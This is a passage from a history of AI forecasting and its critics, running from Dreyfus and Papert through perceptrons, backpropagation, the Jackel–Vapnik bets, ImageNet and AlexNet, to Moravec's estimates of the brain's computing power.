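Dreyfus used the term *fringe consciousness* for a background awareness of things one is not attending to. In commentary that Simon had published, a chess player first noticed that a rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that a person considers well under 100 positions before a move, so the player can hardly have found the rook by checking everything on the board. Dreyfus described this process as "zeroing in" followed by "counting out", and argued that programs could only count out.

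Dreyfus also argued that programs lacked the human ability to tell the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program that planned logical proofs by ignoring unimportant details. It used twelve operations, which the programmers had already sorted into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus objected that the sorting was the part that required insight, and that people had done it before the program started. This is his most damaging point, and readers could have checked it in Newell, Shaw and Simon's original article.

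The last was *ambiguity tolerance*. "Stand near me" might mean a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, but much closer when said to a child in a crowd. People make the meaning only as exact as the situation requires, whereas a program needed it to be exact from the start.

So far this shows only that programs work differently from people. To get from there to a limit, Dreyfus argued that everyday problems depend on facts that nobody can list in advance. Someone betting on a horse usually needs to know its age, its jockey and its past results. Occasionally it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that checked every such possibility would never finish. One that ignored them would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. He then divided intelligent activity into four areas and made a forecast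 for each:

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's forecast for digital computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Borne out |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, elementary logic | Programmable | Borne out |
| Complex formal | Chess, go | Programmable only to a small extent | Refuted in chess (1997) and go (2016) |
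| Non-formal | Natural language, riddles, distorted patterns | Out of reach | Right about the programs of the time, refuted for digital computers |

He thought significant progress in the last two areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing example. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain by solving the equations for its physics and chemistry, but nobody knew the equations, and solving them would take far too long.

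Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's critique to be poor but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Much of the argument holds on this reading, but its conclusion does not, because Dreyfus recommended working towards "non-digital automata" in the long run and must have meant the hardware there. He mistook a limit of one way of programming for a limit of digital computers, which now translate languages and recognise faces.

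Dreyfus had also considered whether learning could get round the difficulty. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who studied pattern recognition, had written that no program could generate its own features, the properties by which it tells one pattern from another, so every program was limited by the ingenuity of its programmers. Deep networks later overcame this obstacle by learning their features from examples. Dreyfus thought Selfridge and Neisser were, if anything, too optimistic in supposing that features were the problem. He also argued that learning could not solve the problem of language, a possibility Bar-Hillel had left open, because learning a language already required the human abilities that programs lacked.

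### Papert's reply and the 1967 chess game

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, gave the fullest answer to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus relied almost entirely on an anthology of the field's earliest work. Someone who reads only the first papers on a subject will naturally think progress stopped after them.

Papert's best example was chess. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play against a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game with Dreyfus's 1965 sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. That was true of the sentence, but he had also written that the boundary of what computers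 could do "may be near", and had used the poor state of chess programs as evidence. Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development. If so, Dreyfus's method had put the boundary in the wrong place. If not, because the program was not a world champion, then the boundary lay beyond what most people can do and was no reason to call AI researchers deluded.

Simon and Newell's deadline for a computer to become world chess champion passed in November of the same year. Their side's best program played only creditable tournament chess, so the game did not vindicate their forecast.

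Papert also attacked the line that Dreyfus had drawn between checkers and chess. Dreyfus believed that a checkers program could explore all the possibilities as far as twenty moves ahead. Papert gave seven as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a checkers position. Twenty moves ahead then means

$$7^{20} \approx 8 \times 10^{16}$$

sequences, and a computer checking a million of them a second would need about 2,500 years. Checkers programs had to leave things out just as chess programs did. The difference between the games was one of degree, and faster computers and better programs could be expected to shift it.

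Papert's objection about computing capacity has held up best. Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from what Papert called the "puny machines" of the first decade. He never asked the question Papert raised, which was whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do a task that was beyond the computers of the 1950s. He also had no way of recognising a small success that mattered. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted twelve seconds, and anyone who judged it by its duration would have missed that they had found a way to control the aircraft.

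Papert won most of his individual arguments with Dreyfus but was less convincing about the field as a whole, and Dreyfus had the better forecast for the following decade. Papert wrote, "There is no stagnation," yet within about five years most AI researchers had begun to see how hard their problem was. He expected intelligence to come from knowledge and definable operations on it, which would take a large system, and he blamed the limits of past experiments mainly on shortages of money and talented people. He dismissed as romantics those who hoped that intelligence would emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Modern neural networks are large, as he expected intelligent systems to be, but they resemble the machines he dismissed in that they begin training with random weights.

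### Telling good doubts from bad ones

Some of the early doubts deserved to be ignored. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, argued in a 1961 book that machine intelligence was incompatible with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser found no answer in the book to the obvious objection that, if brains can be intelligent without violating the theorem, it is unclear why machines could not. Taube correctly concluded that the optimists were wrong, but his argument would not have helped anyone judge when or how they might succeed.

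Muehlhauser tried to work out what he would have believed at the time. If he had spent fewer than 15 hours studying the field, mostly with optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might well have shared their optimism. With more than 40 hours and a serious purpose, such as advising a funder, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he cannot know what it is like to read Dreyfus without knowing what happened over the next fifty years. His estimate is still plausible, because the best arguments did not depend on hindsight. Anyone at the time could have asked for a date, as Pierce did, or found out who had sorted the twelve operations.

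### The 1984 warning of an "AI winter"

By the early 1980s companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists to a narrow task. One that configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Some people who remembered the 1960s had doubts. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* in 1982 that he feared a fad would raise romantic expectations and end in great disappointment, as had happened before.

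In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel in Austin, Texas, on doubts about the field's forecasts. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it by describing a "deep unease" among researchers who had worked in AI for more than about four years. He asked the audience to suppose that in five years autonomous vehicles didn't work, every start-up had collapsed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. In that case, he said, researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He called this an "AI winter" and wanted his colleagues to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

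Popular accounts often credit someone else with the warning. According to *This week in The History of AI*, a feature on the website AIWS.net, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank issued it at the 1984 meeting. The published transcript of the panel, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), names five speakers: Drew McDermott, Schank, B. Chandrasekaran, John McDermott and the journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop. Minsky is not among them. He may have said something similar elsewhere at the meeting, but the panel is not evidence that he did.

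A *Fortune* article from the same year, quoted by Muehlhauser, gives better evidence of Minsky's doubts. It reports that Minsky and Schank argued that expert systems relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques, which had become practical only because computers were cheaper. They thought significant advances would need new breakthroughs in programming. Minsky, whose 1967 forecast had failed or was about to, was now doubting the field's most popular method, much as the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun doubts language models today. While McDermott reasoned from the field's history, Minsky and Schank gave a technical reason to expect little from expert systems.

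The AI industry kept growing after the panel. It went from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and a company that stopped selling expert systems in 1984 because of the warning would have missed the best years. Mitchell dates the new winter to about five years after the panel. That is close to the interval in McDermott's scenario, although he had offered the scenario as a supposition, not a forecast. She explains the failure of expert systems much as Bar-Hillel might have. The specialists who supplied the rules also relied on common sense that they never thought to mention, so the programs broke down in unfamiliar situations. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised not to use the term "artificial intelligence" in her job applications.

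## Neural networks from the perceptron to AlexNet

The perceptron was the best-known randomly connected, self-organising machine when Papert dismissed such machines in 1968. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed it ten years earlier at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. Over the next four decades, capable people reached opposite judgements about the method behind it, and some recorded their reasons well before anyone knew who was right.

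### Rosenblatt's claims in 1958

A perceptron unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the unit outputs 0 when the right answer is 1, the training procedure raises the weights of the inputs that were on. After the opposite mistake, the procedure lowers them. Mathematicians later proved that if any set of weights gets every training example right, this procedure will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

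In July 1958 the US Navy, which was funding research on the perceptron, demonstrated it to reporters. An IBM 704 simulated the perceptron, which learned after about fifty trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported on 8 July that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The first perceptron, which would read and write, was supposed to be ready in about a year and cost $100,000. Later ones were expected to recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech into another language.

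It is unclear how many of these predictions were Rosenblatt's own. The one with a date failed, since no perceptron of 1959 could read and write in any ordinary sense. The undated ones about faces and speech have come true through neural networks, so they were right about both the outcome and the broad method. These predictions did better than Simon and Newell's, but a reader in 1958 had no good reason to expect that, because the evidence was a program that could tell left from right.

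### Why one layer cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is about the simplest function that defeats a perceptron with one layer of weights. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its value is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Call the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and let $b$ be the threshold with its sign reversed. The unit then outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$, and otherwise 0. To get all four cases right, it needs:

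- for inputs 0 and 0, output 0: $b \le 0$;
- for inputs 1 and 0, output 1: $w_1 + b > 0$;
- for inputs 0 and 1, output 1: $w_2 + b > 0$;
- for inputs 1 and 1, output 0: $w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$.

Adding the two middle inequalities gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. Adding the first and last gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. These contradict each other, so no suitable weights exist for training to find.

A second layer removes the problem. One unit outputs 1 if at least one input is on, and another outputs 1 only if both are. A third unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is above one half. This network computes exclusive-or, and a person can set its weights by hand in a minute.

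### What Minsky and Papert proved and what they guessed

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied machines with a layer of fixed detectors, each taking input from some of the points in a picture, followed by one layer of learned weights. Their theorems covered more than exclusive-or. Such a machine needs at least one detector that takes input from every point to decide whether the number of black points is odd, which is exclusive-or extended to many inputs. Detectors limited to a fixed number of points each cannot determine whether a figure is all in one piece once the picture is large enough, however many detectors there are.

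These 1969 results still hold, but they do not apply to a network that learns its own detectors, and Minsky and Papert knew this. Their intuitive judgement was that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile", but they called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem. They also allowed that someone might discover a powerful theorem about how such networks learn.

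*Perceptrons* contains proofs about single-layer networks and a guess, labelled as such, about multilayer ones. The guess was wrong but reasonable, because in 1969 nobody had a good way to train several layers, whereas the perceptron's training procedure was guaranteed to find a solution if one existed.

The book has a reputation for killing the field, but by one account the decline began four years before its publication, so the book can at most have hastened it. Yann LeCun blamed the book in an interview for Tom Mitchell's podcast. As a student in about 1980, he learned about the perceptron from the transcript of a debate in which Papert praised it, then found that hardly anyone in the West was working on such machines and that Papert had helped to write the book. Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, dates the decline from around 1965, when the main research groups were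 already turning to other work, and adds that Rosenblatt's group lacked funds. Some researchers continued the work under other names, much as McDermott later imagined AI researchers doing. LeCun's examples are "adaptive filters", which became important in modems, and "statistical pattern recognition".

In 1951 Minsky built a machine of about forty artificial neurons that simulated rats in a maze. In a 1981 interview that Liu quotes, he recalled hoping that a large enough network might become able to imagine things. He gave up on this because it was either a bad idea or would take "thousands or millions of neurons", which he couldn't afford. The second possibility turned out to be correct, but nobody could demonstrate it until three decades after the interview.

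### How backpropagation supplied what was missing

In a network with several layers, it is hard to tell which weights caused an error. The training data gives the correct output for the whole network, but not for the units in the middle. One could change each weight slightly and see whether the error falls, but if a unit outputs only 0 or 1, a slight change usually leaves its output the same. LeCun thinks this is the main reason that researchers in the 1960s did not find the multi-layer training procedure they were looking for.

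Backpropagation starts by replacing the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, such as $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the unit's weighted total. A small change in any weight now makes a small change in the error $E$. Let $\delta_j$ stand for how fast the error changes as the total $z_j$ of unit $j$ changes. At the output, one can calculate this directly from the difference between the network's answer and the correct one. For a unit further back, the chain rule of calculus gives

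$$\delta_j = \sigma'(z_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k$$

where $k$ runs over the units that $j$ feeds into, $w_{kj}$ is the weight on each of those connections, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the curve. A middle unit therefore gets blame in proportion to how strongly it influenced the units after it. The slope for the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is then $\delta_j$ times the output of unit $i$, and training moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

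One backward sweep gives the slope for every weight and takes a similar amount of computation to running the network forwards. Testing the weights separately would take at least one run per weight for each small step, or at least 60,000 runs per step for a network with 60,000 weights.

Several people found backpropagation independently. Geoffrey Hinton, in the recorded lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, credits Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho with a linear version in the late 1960s and Paul Werbos with probably the first proper version in 1974. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams found it in 1981, but dropped it after disappointing results on one problem. Hinton, who did the most to promote the method, did not recognise its value until he returned to it in 1985. The three published a convincing demonstration in 1986.

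Others gave up sooner. Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google, heard Hinton speak about neural networks at Berkeley in about 1981. In an interview quoted by Liu, he recalled that he and his fellow students built one and got it to compute exclusive-or. Then they gave it a real problem and let it run overnight and for another day. When it still hadn't settled on an answer, they went back to programs based on hand-written knowledge. Norvig guessed that a modern computer might have finished in five seconds.

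According to The Scientist's *Of Great God Cybernetics And His Fair-Haired Child*, Papert later conceded that neural networks had replaced AI as the favourite child of computer science. But backpropagation had no theorem of the kind that he and Minsky had said might rescue neural networks. It usually finds weights that work but isn't guaranteed to find the best ones, and in the 1990s the lack of a guarantee became one of the main arguments against it.

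### Overfitting and local minima

Hinton says that by the late 1990s most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation. Many preferred support vector machines, which Vladimir Vapnik championed. A support vector machine classifies a new example by comparing it with selected examples from its training data, and it places the boundary between two classes where the gap on either side is widest. Support vector machines needed less skill to use, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory.

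Vapnik's objection concerned overfitting. A model flexible enough to fit anything can match its training examples perfectly and still be useless on new ones, just as a curve with a hundred adjustable coefficients can pass through a hundred random points. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, he framed the question as a choice between minimising errors on the training data and balancing those errors against the model's flexibility.

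He and Alexey Chervonenkis had found a way to measure flexibility, now known as the VC dimension, $h$. It is the largest number of points for which the model can produce every possible labelling. For a single perceptron unit with two inputs, $h$ is 3. It can divide the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but with four points there is always some labelling it can't produce, and for the corners of a square that labelling is exclusive-or. A standard form of the resulting bound, for $n$ training examples, is

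$$\text{error on new cases} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{h\left(\ln\frac{2n}{h}+1\right)+\ln\frac{4}{\eta}}{n}}$$

where $\eta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Suppose $h$ is 1,000 and $\eta$ is 5 per cent. With 5,000 examples, about the number on which LeCun first trained his networks at Bell Labs, the bound allows the error to be 81 percentage points higher on new cases, so it guarantees almost nothing. With a million examples the figure is 9 points. Networks of the period had on the order of ten thousand weights, and the VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights, so the theory gave little assurance that they would work.

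But the actual gap can be one point even when the upper limit is 81. The bound shows when success is guaranteed, so it doesn't justify predicting failure. LeCun's networks were reading handwriting very well.

Piatetsky (2014), in *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab*, asked LeCun about his arguments with Vapnik. LeCun answered that controlling flexibility mattered less than computing a complicated function with limited computation. To recognise a chair, a program has to ignore its position, its size, the lighting and the clutter around it. LeCun thought this was impossible or hopelessly inefficient for a method that compared images pixel by pixel with stored examples, which he had called "glorified template matching". He thought a network with many layers could do it by building up features in stages.

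The second objection was about local minima. Training reduces a network's error through small changes to its weights, and it can stop where no small change helps, even though other weights would give a much lower error. Support vector machines avoid this problem because their error function is convex, so all its local minima are equally low. Backpropagation's supporters shared the worry. In slides for the same lecture course, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues listed poor local optima among the method's problems and wrote that its solutions for deep networks were far from optimal.

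Hinton came to think that the main causes were three other problems: computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets were hundreds of times too small, and people started their networks with weights that were too small. The formula for $\delta_j$ shows why small weights matter. The slope of $\sigma$ is never more than ¼, so if the weights are no larger than 1, the signal along any single path shrinks at least fourfold at every layer. After eight layers, less than one part in 65,000 is left. The early layers then hardly learn, which looks much like being stuck.

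### The bets between Jackel and Vapnik

This dispute was among colleagues. Larry Jackel ran the department at Bell Labs where LeCun and Vapnik worked. With eight others, the three wrote *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995), a comparison of methods for reading handwritten digits. On 14 March 1995 Jackel and Vapnik signed two bets, each for a fancy dinner, with LeCun as the witness. Hinton showed the document in his lecture.

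| | Jackel's position | Vapnik's position | Deadline | Loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | People will understand why big neural networks work well on large data sets, with clear conditions and bounds | They will not, and if Vapnik finds the explanation himself, he still wins | March 2000 | Jackel |
| Second bet | People will still be using networks essentially like those of 1995 | Nobody in their right mind will | March 2005 | Vapnik |

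These forecasts are far better specified than any the founders of symbolic AI made. Each has a deadline and someone who bet against it, and the first also defines what counts as understanding. Jackel lost that bet because nobody had produced the required conditions and bounds by 2000.

The second bet is a little harder to settle, because "essentially like" leaves room for argument, but Vapnik lost it on any ordinary reading. Networks that LeCun had designed in the 1990s were still reading 10 to 20 per cent of American cheques in the early 2000s, and Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio were all training networks in 2005. In 2014 LeCun told Piatetsky that much of the recent practical work was not very different from the networks of the late 1980s. Vapnik later listed neural networks alongside support vector machines as methods that cope with high-dimensional data. He did foresee where his profession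 was heading, though, and would have won a bet that most machine learning researchers would abandon neural networks by 2005.

Hinton says both men were wrong, because the limits on neural networks were practical rather than theoretical. People kept using the networks without understanding them, and they became much more useful as computers and data sets grew. Neither bet was about that growth, although it decided the outcome.

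### The researchers who persisted

Hinton told Communications of the ACM that people had been "very suspicious of the idea you could just learn from the data". The statistician Cosma Shalizi recalls in his notebook *neural nets* that the subject virtually disappeared from the proceedings of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. Bengio, quoted in Deep Dojo's *firsthand history of deep learning*, recalled that he had to pressure his students to work on neural networks because they feared that reviewers would reject their papers. Some reviewers did reject them, on the grounds that "we don't do neural nets anymore".

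According to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, LeCun stopped working on neural networks between 1996 and 2002, although he, Hinton and Bengio are often remembered as never having wavered. He worked on image compression, among other things. Around 2003 the three began what he calls a "conspiracy" to interest their colleagues in learning representations, meaning features that a program finds for itself. The effort got little attention until 2006 or 2007.

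The researchers who were right about deep networks were partly wrong about how people would train them. They won attention at the time by first training the layers on unlabelled data, so that each learned the structure of its input, and then fine-tuning the whole network on labelled examples. This was supposed to overcome the shortage of labels and the poor local optima. It worked and brought people back to the field, but by 2014 LeCun was saying that much of the practical success came from plain backpropagation on labelled data.

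They also left little that a checker could score. LeCun's argument about layers was a sound mechanistic argument and he made it to people who disagreed with him, but it had no date attached. Hinton's faith in neural networks is better documented as a career than as a forecast. (Both Hinton and Bengio made more specific predictions later, with mixed results.)

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, gwern describes what he calls an epistemic trap, which made it hard for outsiders to know whom to believe. When computers are small and data is scarce, researchers get the best results by building in their own knowledge of the problem. A general method that would outperform the others on a large computer looks worst on a small one, so it gets no funding and nobody runs the experiment that would show its promise. gwern can't think of any graph he ought to have believed in the 1990s.

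The doubters deserve some criticism because they had evidence that neural networks worked, though they also had respectable reasons for discounting it. Neural networks were already among the best methods for recognizing handwriting. Norvig's interviewer recalled the Stanford researcher Daphne Koller telling him in about 2003 that the best handwriting systems were neural networks, but that the approach was too ad hoc to be worth concentrating on. Norvig had noticed the same success and attributed it to tuning the system to its particular data set, which was a fair suspicion when the data set had only a few thousand examples.

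### Fei-Fei Li's bet on data

The data came from Fei-Fei Li, who wasn't thinking about neural networks. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how, as a doctoral student at Caltech, she built a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories and noticed that programs for recognising objects did better with larger and more varied data. When she moved to Princeton in January 2007, she decided to cover every kind of object people recognise, which one scientist had estimated at about 30,000. She took her categories from the concrete nouns in a database of English words, which gave her 22,000.

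Li and her student Jia Deng worked out that choosing and labelling the images with student helpers would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, cut this to two years. Three people looked at each image. The finished set, ImageNet, had 14 million images. A mentor told Li she had taken the idea too far. In 2009 she got a place in a poster session at the main computer vision conference.

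Li then turned ImageNet into a competition, with a reduced set of 1,000 categories and 1.4 million images. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner was barely better than the 2010 winner. "If ImageNet was a bet," she wrote in her memoir, "it was time to start wondering if we'd lost."

Fei-Fei Li forecast that image recognition would improve a great deal if programs had far more varied examples to learn from. She based this on a small trend she had measured herself, and she was right. For the first two years of the ImageNet competition, her forecast seemed to have failed because the competing programs could not make much use of the data. She had made no claim about method, and she was astonished when a neural network, AlexNet, won, because she had thought such networks were obsolete.

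### AlexNet in 2012

The 2012 winner was AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto. Competitors had five guesses for each image, and an image counted as an error only if all five were wrong. AlexNet's error rate was about 15 per cent. The runner-up, which used established methods, had an error rate of about 26 per cent, no better than the previous year's winner.

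AlexNet was a convolutional network, the type LeCun had developed at Bell Labs. The early layers of such a network slide small detectors across the whole image, using the same weights everywhere. A detector that learns to find a vertical edge in one corner can find one anywhere, and the network needs far fewer weights than if it learned each position separately. AlexNet had five convolutional layers and three ordinary ones.

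AlexNet differed from LeCun's earlier networks mostly in size. His 1998 network for reading documents had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Its units also passed positive totals through unchanged, so the slope was 1 and the training signal didn't shrink as it did with the older S-shaped curve. With so many parameters and little more than a million images, overfitting was a real danger, and Vapnik had been right that it needed controlling. AlexNet used dropout to limit it, switching off randomly chosen units during training so that the network couldn't rely too heavily on any of them.

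The computing power came from two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. Each could do 512 calculations at once, and together they trained the network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. Nvidia had made its cards programmable for general purposes in 2006. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had weather simulation and oil exploration in mind. Nvidia's share price had fallen 70 per cent by the end of 2008.

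Krizhevsky presented the result to a packed room in Florence that October. Afterwards LeCun stood up and called it a turning point in the history of computer vision, adding, "This is proof." The result strongly supported Hinton's diagnosis, since a network of almost the old design had succeeded once it had a thousand times the parameters and enough images. It was weaker evidence that the doubters of 1995 had been foolish. At that time nobody could build such large networks or had collected enough data to train them, and the networks that did exist were disappointing on anything much harder than digits.

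### Karpathy's post of October 2012

Karpathy (2012), a doctoral student at Stanford, published a gloomy blog post about the field on 22 October, in the same month as the Florence presentation. *The state of Computer Vision and AI* uses a photograph of a man weighing himself while Barack Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale. People in the background are laughing.

Andrej Karpathy listed what a viewer needs to know to get the joke. Some of the figures are reflections in mirrors. A scale measures force, so the foot will make the reading too high. The man on the scale can't see behind him, and people are sensitive about their weight. He is about to be confused, which the others know and he doesn't. Presidents also don't usually behave like this. Karpathy pointed out that programs of the time were tested on attaching a single label to an image. He called the state of the field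 "pathetic" compared with the task ahead.

He was familiar with neural networks. According to *Heroes of Deep Learning*, an interview series by Andrew Ng, he first encountered AI in Hinton's class at Toronto and later served as the human benchmark for ImageNet. He got about 5 per cent of the competition's images wrong when he tested himself, and by 2015 networks were doing better. This doesn't refute the post, because he had said that labelling images was too easy a task.

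The post accurately described the state of the field in 2012. AlexNet might have labelled the scale, but it could not represent what the man on it believed. The post gives no date for success, so "very, very far" can't be scored strictly, though most people would take it to mean more than about a decade. In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 included the model's explanation of why a photograph of a bulky monitor cable plugged into a phone was funny. OpenAI chose that example, so it shows that such explanations had become possible, but not how reliable they were.

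*Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) uses Karpathy's photograph to look back at the field's progress twelve years later. The photograph is no longer a very good test, because it and Karpathy's explanation of the joke have been on the web for years, and a model that explains the joke may have been trained on that explanation. A new photograph with an equally indirect joke would be a fairer test.

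Karpathy's ideas about method can be judged more firmly. He thought it "seemingly inescapable" that computers might need bodies and years of experience in the world before they could interpret scenes as people do. The models that later explained visual jokes learned without bodies, from images and an enormous amount of text in which people had already described how scales work and how they feel about their weight. Karpathy mentioned people who favored a similar approach, arguing that the field needed only much more data "from images, video, maybe text" and a clever learning algorithm, but he thought they were missing crucial pieces.

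## Forecasts based on computing power

AlexNet won in 2012 partly because graphics cards had become fast enough to train it. The roboticist Hans Moravec had been arguing since the 1970s that computers were not powerful enough for AI, and he tried to estimate when they would be. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that the idea came to him at Stanford while he was programming a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, to judge depth from pairs of pictures. The machine was far too slow to do even this in real time, so he reasoned that computers were much further from doing the work of a whole nervous system.

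### The missing factor of a million

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated how far computers fell short of the human brain in processing power. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a million points. He estimated that the human visual system applies about a thousand layers of simple operations, such as detecting edges, to ten images a second, or 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this factor to about 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. A separate estimate for the whole brain, based on 40 billion neurons that could each switch a thousand times a second, gave a factor of about a million.

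Moravec thought this gap explained the field's disappointing progress. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly," and compared researchers to engineers trying to design a perfect wing because they had only a feeble engine. In his view, researchers were looking for clever shortcuts that might not exist.

He also predicted that human equivalence would be "within reach" by 1986. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and he expected cheap microprocessors to make computing a hundred times cheaper in the next five years and ten times cheaper again in the five after that. In 1976 about $1,000 bought a small computer that he considered only somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so by 1986 a million dollars would buy the power of a million such machines. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, still thought human equivalence might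 come "perhaps by the next decade".

The price forecast failed badly. Moravec (1998) wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that a typical mid-1980s workstation cost about $10,000 and ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), roughly the speed of a PDP-10. A million dollars therefore bought a hundred of these, about one ten-thousandth of the computing power he had forecast.

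### McCarthy's objection

McCarthy wrote a reply to Moravec's 1976 essay within three weeks. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he doubted that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. But he conceded that the shortest path might include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

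He found a way to test Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. If vision takes a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 should be able to process one picture fully in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he knew a brute-force solution, he could demonstrate it, though slowly.

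McCarthy was right that no such program existed. But his test doesn't measure how computing power helps research. Someone who waits two days for each picture can't compare many ideas by experiment, as Moravec wanted to do, or train a program on large numbers of pictures. A single pass through the 1.4 million pictures in the ImageNet competition would take about 7,000 years at 160,000 seconds per picture.

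In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec later answered the view that hardware was sufficient and only concepts were missing. He allowed that this could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. The history of computer vision partly supports both Moravec and McCarthy. Networks that recognise objects well needed backpropagation, which nobody in McCarthy's laboratory was using in 1976, and far more computing power than anyone had then. One specialised AI chip now provides roughly a billion times the power of a PDP-10, but there is no reason to think that the programs of 1976 would become intelligent if run on it.

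### From the retina to the brain

Moravec redid his calculation more carefully for his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and again ten years later. He started from the retina because biologists understood it well and because robot vision programs already did a similar job. In the 1998 version, the retina detects edges or movements at about a million places in each image and handles about ten images a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

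$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9$$

instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

| Step | 1988 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the retina | 1 billion operations a second | 1 billion instructions a second |
| Scaling up to the brain | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |
| Matching the brain | 10 trillion a second | 100 trillion a second |
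| When the hardware would arrive | In a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 | In home computers before 2030 |

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step, since it assumes that the rest of the brain computes in much the same way. Moravec recalled that he had scaled by the number of neurons in the 1980s and switched to volume in the 1990s, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His 1998 paper gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, so scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000, a hundredth of the factor he got by using volume.

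Moravec wrote that AI programs had about 500 MIPS available in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the brain, would take a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. By his account, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Continuing these rates from 1998 gives 2033, 2024 and 2016. At the 18-month rate, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the date by only five years.

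Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a hundredth or a third would have sounded just as plausible.

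### Why Moravec discounted the early failures

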